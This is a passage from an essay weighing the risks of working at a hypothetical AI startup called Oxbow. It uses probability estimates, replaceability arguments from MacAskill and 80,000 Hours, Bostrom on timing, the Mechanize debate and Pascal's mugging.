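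OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them, and people remained central to the work. A neolab with a good idea and few staff might gain a lot from such agents. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A neolab with a different method is most likely to succeed if the large labs' methods stall.

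A firm's track record can then move the estimate up or down. An applicant can ask what Oxbow's founders expected to achieve by now, and whether they achieved it. Past breakthroughs are also evidence, though weaker if they came at a lab with far more computing power than Oxbow has. Results that outsiders can test are better evidence than backing from a famous investor, who may expect to make money even if Oxbow never builds superintelligence.

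### Two sets of odds

Founders have reason to give investors high odds of success, and worried founders have reason to privately believe the odds are low. Suppose Oxbow's founder tells investors there is a 10% chance of success but tells a worried friend it is 0.2%. With the chance of spillovers still at 38%, the added risk is 0.538 points using the first estimate and 0.048 using the second, an elevenfold difference. The founder should use the same estimate when raising money and when judging the firm's expected harm.

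Investors can consistently back a firm that they think will probably fail. If they value Oxbow at $10 billion and think success would make it worth $500 billion, a 2% chance of success justifies the price even if failure leaves them nothing. If they expect a failed Oxbow to sell for $3 billion to a larger firm that wants its team, a 1.4% chance is enough. Neither figure accounts for the years they would have to wait. An investor might also estimate a higher chance of success than the engineer does because the investor is thinking of commercial success. But the founder should use the same probability for the same event with every audience.

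People who think Oxbow is the careful firm have the opposite temptation, to overestimate its chance of success. They need that chance to be above 1.3%, so they should be most suspicious of their estimate when it comes out just above that. Ord similarly argues that being very uncertain about when AI will arrive doesn't entitle anyone to choose the most convenient date.

### Multiplying many cautious guesses

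Multiplying the probabilities of many steps that must all succeed can make almost any project look hopeless. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this method to AI as a whole in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They divided the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. They gave 60% to inventing the algorithms, 40% to finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, 16% to running it for less than $25 an hour, 60% to building cheap, capable robots, and 46% to a huge expansion of chip and power production. The other five steps were avoiding delays from regulation, caution prompted by AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions, which they put at between 70% and 95% each. The product of all ten is 0.4%.

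Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, at 80% they give 11%, and at 70% less than 3%, so slightly underestimating each probability makes the final one much too low. They named two possible errors, overlooking other routes to the same result and failing to make each step properly conditional on the ones before, and argued that they had avoided both. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's, but would also face more war and regulation.

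Three years later, the steps that concern software look much less doubtful. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

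Models do worse where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the benchmarks also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research. Naam finds that the length of tasks agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

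This doesn't settle a forecast about 2043 that also depends on robots and chip factories, but it does expose a weakness in the method. If someone had become certain in 2023 that the first two steps, the algorithms and the fast learning, would succeed, the final estimate would have risen only from 0.4% to 1.7%, because the eight other guesses would still have kept it low. An estimate that changes so little when its two biggest scientific doubts are removed is not a good guide to how worried anyone should be.

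The forecast is also limited to transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which is a narrower category than dangerous AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a superintelligence's cost would hardly matter if it needed to design a deadly weapon only once. So even someone who accepts their figure should not use it as the chance that anyone builds a system capable of catastrophe by 2043.

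The same mistake is easy to make about one firm. The engineer might say that Oxbow needs a correct idea (20%), enough money (30%), enough staff (50%), enough chips (50%) and a win over the large labs (10%). Multiplying these gives a 0.15% chance of success. But if the idea is correct and early results show it, investors will probably offer money, which can pay for staff and chips. If money, staff and chips are each 80% likely once the idea has worked, and the chance of beating the large labs is 30%, Oxbow's chance of success is about 3%. That is twenty times the first estimate, with the chance that the idea is correct still at 20%. Nvidia's investment in SSI suggests how quickly money can follow apparent progress.

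### Benefits and the cost of delay

Oxbow's work might also do a lot of good. Bengio and colleagues note that AI is already useful in healthcare, scientific research and education, and a firm that never reaches superintelligence might still add to those benefits. The largest claimed benefit is that superintelligence could prevent most deaths, in which case more people would die if AI developed more slowly.

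Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument in detail. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's death rate for ever. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

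$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits compare launching now with never launching. Taking a job at Oxbow can at most change the launch date, so it is more relevant to compare risk with time. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 470 days. Oxbow's 0.138 points amount to 11 million expected deaths, the number that occur in about 65 days.

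Suppose a superintelligence that ends nearly all deaths arrives a year sooner if Oxbow succeeds, and a month sooner if it fails with spillovers. On average, Oxbow then prevents 0.02 × 365 + 0.38 × 30 days of deaths, or about 19 days, which is well short of the expected harm of 65 days. If success adds only 1 percentage point of risk, the expected harm is 27 days of deaths, which is fairly close to the benefit. But if a world that avoids catastrophe has only an even chance of getting such medical advances, the benefit falls to about nine days.

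Bostrom then asks how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. At today's death rate, about 0.8% of the people alive would die during a year's delay, so by this count waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. His models use a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, roughly three times as high, which makes a short delay look worse. The best delay in these models is usually under ten years, except when the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because the risk soon falls, and very slow progress does too because waiting lowers the risk so little.

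For many settings of Bostrom's models, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, because researchers could then test the real system. This is a better argument for capabilities work than the 97% figure, but it depends on whoever reaches AGI first pausing. If Oxbow's ideas help a lab that would deploy immediately for fear of its rivals, they bring the danger closer without the pause that was meant to reduce it.

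Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly counts their wellbeing, not what they would choose. Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations, and he warns in his opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors also bear on the best timing overall. Including future generations changes the answer enormously, because extinction would prevent all their lives, whereas a year's delay would harm them very little. Bostrom showed in 2003 that when future generations are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

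Less extreme assumptions can still justify accepting some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger ones. That is a reason to be wary when the people who would benefit most from an early launch also choose the numbers used in the calculation.

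### When it is unclear whether speed helps or harms

Even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe may not know whether faster AI makes it more likely. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delaying AI gives researchers more time to make it safe but also prolongs the period in which other technologies, such as synthetic biology, pose dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. Delay tends to help if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and to hurt if it is small.

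The people whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about this too. One thought the considerations on both sides were of similar size. If AGI comes sooner, there is less time for alignment research and regulation, but perhaps also fewer companies building it when it matters most. Another thought the harm from speeding up completely outweighed the benefits, and gave an example. Suppose humanity would survive for only five years after inventing AGI unless it solved a safety problem that takes 20 years to study without AGI, or 10 years with it. Researchers could do half the work in the five years with AGI, so they would need ten years beforehand to do the other half. If AGI were due in exactly ten years, a firm that brought it forward by one year would leave them too little time.

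The example is persuasive if such problems exist and people are already working on them, but much less so if most useful safety research needs the advanced system itself, as Bostrom assumes in his case for a late pause. A third respondent suggested looking at what each project does. Some work makes a model more useful without making it any harder to control, while work that makes large models more efficient to train probably brings AGI closer.

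Not knowing the sign is different from knowing that the effect is zero. The 0.1 points for Oxbow's spillovers might stand for a 60% chance that they add 0.3 points and a 40% chance that they remove 0.2:

$$0.6 \times 0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

An engineer who is far from sure that Oxbow's spillovers are harmful can still have good reason to count them as harmful on average. The average would be zero only if the benefits were more likely or larger, and the engineer should have some reason for thinking they are. The engineer may also be able to find out more before signing a contract. For instance, if alignment researchers outside the firm agree that Oxbow's method makes models easier to supervise, the engineer should raise the 40% estimate.

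### Which inputs change the answer

The table below changes one assumption about Oxbow at a time, first with a 2% chance of success and then with 0.2%. The chance of spillovers is 38% throughout, and a minus sign means Oxbow makes catastrophe less likely.

| Assumption | Added risk at 2% (points) | Added risk at 0.2% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| As first described | 0.138 | 0.048 |
| Success adds 1 point, not 5 | 0.058 | 0.040 |
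| Success adds 20 points | 0.438 | 0.078 |
| Success removes 3 points | −0.022 | 0.032 |
| Spillovers add 0.01 points, not 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.014 |
| Spillovers add 0.5 points | 0.290 | 0.200 |
| Spillovers remove 0.1 points | 0.062 | −0.028 |

If Oxbow has a 2% chance of success, its expected harm depends heavily on what success would do. If the chance is 0.2%, people can disagree twentyfold about how dangerous success would be and their estimates of the expected harm will still be within a factor of two, at 0.040 and 0.078 points. The effect of spillovers then matters far more. So an engineer who is confident that a neolab will fail should spend less time thinking about what would happen if it built superintelligence and more time finding out what it publishes and who would hire its staff.

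Changing several assumptions together is safer, because they are often connected. A very good idea raises both Oxbow's chance of success and the value of what it leaves to others. An engineer who picks the most reassuring figure for each assumption may describe a firm that couldn't exist, with an idea good enough to attract billions of dollars but of no use to anyone else.

These figures cover the whole firm, not one engineer's share of its work. They also depend on the assumption that nobody else would have had the same idea a few months later. If another lab was about to publish Oxbow's method anyway, most of the 0.038 points from spillovers would belong in the baseline.

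## Whether someone else would have done the work anyway

If there is an even chance that another lab would have found Oxbow's method at about the same time, half of the 0.038 points from spillovers belongs in the baseline. Oxbow's total then falls from 0.138 to 0.119 points, or from 1 in 725 to about 1 in 840.

*Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work or supplied the same money. Founders appeal to it when they say the technology is coming no matter who builds it, and engineers when they say another applicant would take the job. One claim can be true while the other is false. For example, if five labs are about to publish the same method, losing one makes little difference to the world, even if that lab could never replace its best researcher.

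### Mechanize and the claim that automation is inevitable

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and forecasts AI progress, announced a startup that aims to automate all work. One of them had co-founded Epoch. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes a plan to build simulated workplaces where AI models can practise whole jobs, including long projects with no clear measure of success. A model attempts a task, the simulation scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The founders call the potential market "absurdly large" because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. Their backers were Daniel Gross, who was then at SSI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch.

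The reaction was hostile. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and the company "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". Another critic took the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier capabilities work. The worry about speed is understandable, because a model that can complete a long office project can probably also do more of an AI lab's work. Training data meant for accountants could therefore bring superintelligence closer.

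In early replies, Besiroglu argued that people would earn more in roles that AI could not fill, and that they also have income from rents, dividends and welfare. That doesn't answer Elmore, who was objecting to the danger.

The founders published a fuller defence six months later. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say barriers can only delay its arrival. They argue that AI that fully replaces human workers is certain to come, because it will be far more useful than AI that only assists them, and any country that refuses it will fall behind. The only real choice, they write, is whether to hasten this revolution or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

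People who argue that someone else would have done the work anyway mainly cite how often inventors come up with the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids and professional armies.

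Barnett and his co-founders think a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage will always get built, and they also address the obvious counterexamples. The United States held back nuclear power, but it had coal and gas to use instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

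Even if all of this is right, it concerns where technology ends up, and much of the disagreement about AI is over when it gets there. The founders say that GPT-4 followed quickly once the necessary computing power existed, arriving in 2022 rather than around 2020. Two years is quick by the standards of the telephone, but AI's time horizon, as METR measures it, went from about an hour to as much as 27 hours in less than two years. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A firm that brings full automation forward by one month would then add about 0.08 points to the risk, more than half of Oxbow's total, even if automation was certain to come eventually.

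The examples of simultaneous invention suggest that removing one inventor seldom delays an invention by much. But the examples were selected, and a list of famous coincidences can't show how often an idea was possible for twenty years before anyone had it. The founders also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that discoveries made only once were the exception. His view is better support than the list, but an average over all of science is weak evidence about one unusual lab.

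Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the founders, rejects total determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies come first. The order matters a good deal for safety, because the world is better placed if methods for supervising AI agents arrive before agents that can run a company, even if both arrive eventually. More evidence may not settle the dispute over determinism. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change.

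Mechanize's founders argue that full automation is inevitable, but they also think it is desirable, chiefly because it could bring medical cures and vast abundance. Anyone who agrees that it is desirable doesn't need inevitability as an excuse for doing the work. An employee who thinks the work is dangerous needs that excuse more, but the company's stated aims weaken it. It says it wants to realise AI's potential "as soon as possible", and the founders end their essay by inviting engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. If the company doesn't affect when automation arrives, there is little point in joining it, and if it does, it is partly responsible for the harm from haste.

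### Neglected approaches and copies of the leaders

How replaceable a firm is depends heavily on whether anyone else is trying the same approach. An anonymous expert consulted by 80,000 Hours said that capabilities work may have less effect if it closely resembles what others are already doing. The firms that are hardest to replace are often the least likely to succeed, because other labs usually have some reason for not trying an approach.

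Suppose a hypothetical firm copies the leading labs' method and has a 5% chance of reaching superintelligence a month before any of them would have. On average, it brings superintelligence forward by 5% of a month, or about a day and a half. A second hypothetical firm works on a method that nobody else believes in. It has only a 0.5% chance of success, but without it the world would have waited another five years. On average, it brings superintelligence forward by about nine days, six times as much as the first firm, even though it is a tenth as likely to succeed.

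The five years may be an overestimate. If OpenAI was going to build superintelligence by its own method in two years, the second firm can bring it forward by two years at most, however original its idea is. Its average effect then falls to less than four days. A neglected approach makes the most difference when the large labs' methods have stalled, which is also when a neolab has its best chance of winning.

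So an employee of the second firm can fairly say that it will probably fail, but not that someone else would do the work anyway. An employee of a well-funded copy of another firm can fairly say that someone else would do the work, but not that the firm will probably fail. Both statements are true of a copy with little money, and most of the harm such a firm can do comes from the model weights it releases or any pressure it puts on its rivals.

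It is often hard to tell whether someone else would do a firm's work anyway. Flapping Airplanes has said publicly that it wants to train models on less data, so an applicant can find out who else is trying to do this. SSI keeps its method secret, and Sutskever may not know how close other labs are to the same idea. If nobody else is working on a firm's method, that counts in the firm's favour when the method would make AI easier to control.

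### MacAskill's defence of controversial jobs

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she turns the job down, someone slightly less efficient will take it and save nine, so her taking it saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill argues that she could often do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away, because the person who would otherwise have had the well-paid job would probably have given little.

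Some of the best-paid jobs do harm, and here the same subtraction works in Sophie's favour. MacAskill claims that it is often better to earn money for good causes in a "morally controversial" career than to earn less in an innocuous one. Such careers include jobs in the oil and arms industries and parts of finance, but not working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, which he thinks nobody should do for any cause.

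In MacAskill's first case, Sophie considers a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company whose emissions harm everyone in the world a little. If she refuses, someone else will do the job and emit at least as much. Nobody is worse off if she takes it, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. MacAskill says that the world's poorest people, if they understood the situation, would all ask her to accept.

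In the second, harder case, a trader who speculates on wheat makes prices less stable, which hurts poor people. If she stayed out, her replacement would make different trades and hurt different people, so some people are worse off because of her. MacAskill replies that she doesn't intend the harm. If she does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, her donations have to do far more good than her trading does harm. He thinks that saving 101 people would not justify foreseeably killing 100 others.

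In the third case, which is real, Oskar Schindler ran factories that supplied the German army and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. He also ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Almost everyone admires him for it, and MacAskill says that anyone who thinks it wrong to work for a harmful organisation has to explain why Schindler was an exception.

An AI catastrophe is more like the oil case than the wheat case because it would harm everyone, so replacing one engineer with another doesn't shift the danger from one group of people to another. If an engineer at Oxbow adds no more risk than the next candidate would, nobody is exposed to extra danger. But MacAskill's argument also depends on making people better off, and an engineer who joins for the interesting work and keeps the salary doesn't do that.

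The claim that the harm would be the same whoever took the job is weaker at a research lab. An oil company's emissions probably depend very little on which engineer it hires. At Oxbow the danger comes from research progress, and a better researcher makes more progress. Schindler reduced the harm by running his factories badly. An engineer at Oxbow could imitate him only by secretly doing poor work, which would mean deceiving colleagues every day, and Oxbow would probably notice.

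### George and the chemical weapons factory

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case to show what this kind of reasoning leaves out. As MacAskill retells it, George opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, someone else will take the job, work with far greater zeal, and produce more weapons. If only consequences mattered, George should accept. Williams thought George still had a strong ethical reason to refuse, because the work would go against his deepest commitments.

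MacAskill accepts this about George but thinks few people are in his position. Many graduates have no deep commitment against the oil industry or finance, and others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may hate the thought of working for an oil company because most people who do so harm the climate, and overlook that her salary there could fund more climate work than she could fund from any other job. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks this took more integrity than refusing would have.

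George's case is often a poor fit for someone with an offer from an AI lab. The argument for accepting was that George would do the job reluctantly and keep out a zealot. But a lab with many applicants is likely to choose the most able and enthusiastic, so the person holding the offer is probably the zealot. Someone excited by the work needs a different defence. And a person who thinks Oxbow's work could kill everyone, and has organised much of their life around preventing that, has the kind of commitment Williams had in mind.

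### Why 80,000 Hours withdrew its support

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, promoted replaceability in its early days and sometimes used it as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In 2015 it changed its advice and apologised, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It still thought the basic argument was sound. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 extra lives, because another surgeon would have performed some of them. But nobody had shown how many fewer, and people were treating "fewer" as "almost none". If half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a lot of harm.

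80,000 Hours gave three reasons why the discount may be small. An employer that loses its first choice may not find anyone else at the same salary. The first choice is often much better than the second, which is why that person got the offer. And whoever misses out goes to work somewhere else, where their work also has effects. 80,000 Hours advised people who want to rely on replaceability to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

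80,000 Hours' later advice applies this to AI companies. The organization thinks an offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so one more willing person probably means more gets done. That evidence is incomplete, because a company can pay enormous sums for a few dozen famous researchers and still have hundreds of good applicants for an ordinary engineering post.

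There is also a moral objection that more information about applicants would not remove. It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is about to shoot them. The victim is no worse off, but most people think whoever fired first has wronged them.

Refusals can affect other people's choices too. One of the 80,000 Hours experts thought that if everyone worried about the risks refused to do capabilities work, they would have a good influence on the field, and that those who do the work undermine this influence. A single refusal probably changes little, but if refusal were common, firms would find it harder to replace anyone who refused.

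### What one recruit adds

The engineer with an offer from Oxbow can put numbers on this. Suppose the engineer would add 0.3% to the firm's output, which is about right for one of 330 equally productive people. Without this engineer, there is a 70% chance that Oxbow fills the post with someone 80% as good and a 30% chance that the post stays empty. On average, 56% of the engineer's work would have happened anyway, so the net share is

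$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44.$$

Multiplying by the engineer's contribution and by Oxbow's total gives the added risk of catastrophe:

$$0.44 \times 0.003 \times \frac{1}{725} \approx 0.0000018,$$

or about 1.8 in a million.

This assumes that risk is proportional to output, so a firm that does 1% more work adds 1% more risk. The assumption is convenient but could be wrong in either direction. Oxbow may have too few computers to keep all its engineers busy, in which case the last one hired adds much less than 0.3%. Or the project may depend on a single unsolved problem, in which case someone who could solve it might account for a third of Oxbow's chance of success, and most of the staff for almost none.

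How much risk a recruit adds also depends on the size of the firm. Flapping Airplanes had 11 employees in January 2026, so each person was about 9% of the staff. If a firm that small carried as much risk as Oxbow, a typical recruit would add a risk of 55 in a million, thirty times as much as the engineer at Oxbow. A firm with 11 people probably carries less risk in total, but an early recruit still has a much larger share in whatever it does.

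The analysis so far omits what the candidate who misses out does next. In practice that person will take another job, quite possibly at another AI lab. The table shows how this changes the result, assuming that work at the rival lab is as dangerous as the same work at Oxbow unless a row gives a different figure.

| What the displaced candidate does | Net share of the engineer's work | Added risk (per million) |
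|---|---|---|
| Leaves AI | 44% | 1.8 |
| Joins a rival and displaces someone who leaves AI | 69% | 2.8 |
| Joins a rival in a post that would have stayed empty | 100% | 4.1 |
| Joins a rival where the same work is twice as dangerous, in a post that would have stayed empty | 156% | 6.5 |
| Does safety research that removes as much risk as the same work at Oxbow would add | −12% | −0.5 |

The second row uses the same 70% and 80% for the rival's post. If the person displaced there also finds capabilities work, and so does the next one, the total rises back towards 4.1. The field has gained one more worker, and it hardly matters which post the newcomer takes. For most posts, this is more realistic than assuming that unsuccessful applicants stop looking for AI work, because people who nearly got a job at one lab tend to apply to others.

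The same reasoning applies to the engineer's own alternatives. An engineer who would otherwise do equally dangerous work at OpenAI adds nobody to the field by joining Oxbow, and could lower the risk if Oxbow is less likely to succeed or more careful with what it learns. But if the engineer would otherwise do safety research, joining Oxbow means giving that up, and the loss could easily be larger than 1.8 in a million.

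### One researcher in six thousand

One expert 80,000 Hours consulted made a similar estimate for the whole field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by about 1/6,000. The expert thought this effect was small compared with the good a worried person could do by gaining skills and influence inside the field, especially when capabilities work already had billions of dollars in funding.

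A researcher's share of the field can be roughly converted into added risk. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the current pace, and progress is proportional to the number of researchers. One more researcher working for the whole period would then bring AGI forward by about 15 hours. If a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, arriving 15 hours sooner would raise it by about 17 in a million, or about 7 in a million if the same 44% discount for replacement applies.

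Both figures are higher than the 1.8 for the recruit at Oxbow, even though 1/6,000 is a far smaller fraction than 0.3%. This is because Oxbow will probably fail and much of its staff's work will come to nothing, whereas the field as a whole is much more likely to succeed. On these numbers, joining a neolab is less dangerous than joining the field in an average position, although comparing only the fractions would lead to the opposite conclusion.

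The attendance figure is five years old, and the field has grown since, which makes each person's share smaller. But many of the people at an academic conference have little to do with frontier models, so the share of a person who does work on them should be larger. The assumption that everyone contributes equally is the weakest part of the estimate. Another of the experts said that top researchers and engineers are single-handedly responsible for large amounts of progress, while a third thought that the effect of one more engineer or researcher was usually small. Both can be right if a few people contribute a great deal and most contribute very little. An applicant then needs to know which group they are in, and a competing offer from a leading lab is better evidence of that than their own modest opinion of their abilities.

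The expert who gave the 1/6,000 estimate also said that the argument does not apply to major labs or funders, whose choices affect many researchers at once. For the same reason, it does not apply to founders, and probably not to anyone whose arrival would persuade several colleagues to follow.

### When AI does much of the work

All of these estimates assume that people produce a lab's output, which is becoming less accurate. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). By October he was calling that number meaningless because AI now influenced every piece of code the company touched (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*).

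AI can write most of a firm's code without doing most of its research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it from start to finish. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, reports that the share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The other 88% or so still needed a person's edits. The article also reports that people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong, and that DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities had risen slightly faster since April, though the difference was not statistically significant.

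The finding of no acceleration rests on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, and the company has an interest in a reassuring answer. The finding also dated quickly. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that by the end of November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was driving Gemini's recent gains. METR had already found that AI probably accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. But *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August humans were still selecting the research goals across the industry. Pichai described a similar division of labour in October, with agents helping researchers to build models.

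This makes it easier to replace a recruit whose job is mostly writing code to a specification. Suppose Oxbow can't find a second candidate but its agents can do half of the engineer's work. The 30% chance of an empty post then means losing only half of that work, so the net share falls from 44% to 29% and the added risk from 1.8 to 1.2 in a million. The job market also makes replacement easier. Semafor cites a Stanford analysis in which employment among younger software developers had fallen 20% from its peak in late 2022, so a junior post probably attracts more good applicants than it used to. If Oxbow had a 95% chance of finding someone 90% as good, the engineer would add only about 0.6 in a million to the risk, even without agents.

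The effect is likely to grow for someone who decides what the agents work on. If Oxbow keeps up its output with 110 people instead of 330, each person accounts for about 0.9% of that output, and the same calculation gives an added risk of 5.5 in a million. Good judgement about which experiments to run is also harder to find than the ability to write code, so assuming a 70% chance of finding someone 80% as good may be too optimistic for this role. With a 40% chance of finding someone 60% as good, the net share is 76% and the added risk is about 9.4 in a million, about five times the original estimate.

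## Very small chances of very large harm

The engineer with an offer from Oxbow would add about 1.8 in a million, or roughly 1 in 550,000, to the risk of catastrophe, after allowing for whoever would otherwise do the work. Few people would turn down a job they wanted over a chance that small, and the engineer may feel entitled to treat it as zero.

An engineer who goes by expected harm can't dismiss any chance of catastrophe as too small to matter, because a large enough harm can always make up for a low probability. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, a 1.8 in a million chance of it would amount to 14,400 expected deaths, and a chance a thousand times smaller would still amount to about 14. The trouble is that the same reasoning applies to chances that hardly anyone takes seriously.

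### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal a reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet because he always maximises expected value. If he had put the chance a million times lower, the mugger could have made up for it by offering a million times as many days.

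According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem, and the mugger in his original version threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. If Pascal gives in to such threats, anyone willing to describe a bad enough outcome could dictate what he does.

Philosophers call the view behind Pascal's choice *fanaticism*. It holds that any chance, however tiny, of something good enough is better than any certain good.

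### A cut-off for small chances

One way to refuse the mugger is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes several proposals. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) argues that people should ignore very small chances whatever the stakes, and suggests a cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion. The philosopher Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that people may ignore them.

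Whether the engineer could ignore a 1.8 in a million chance depends on the cut-off. The engineer could ignore it under Buffon's or Condorcet's figure, but not under Monton's, because the chance is 3.6 billion times that cut-off. Monton's figure is just high enough to let someone refuse Bostrom's mugger.

Monton argues mainly that people live only once and make too few decisions for very unlikely bets to succeed. Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a rule that lets people ignore chances of zero must leave some margin for error.

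*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) rejects both arguments. If Smith's rule needs a margin, then a rule that includes the margin needs one too, and people could repeat this step until they had excused themselves from considering anything, though Smith may intend a weaker version that avoids this. Monton's argument is more plausible when someone's own life is at stake, but how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and over enough choices even unlikely outcomes happen. Wilkinson admits that this reply is not decisive. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that small chances don't matter, and cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

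Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that avoiding fanaticism means rejecting a plausible principle. In their example, someone about to die holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner almost certainly dies that night. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to refuse one of the swaps, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

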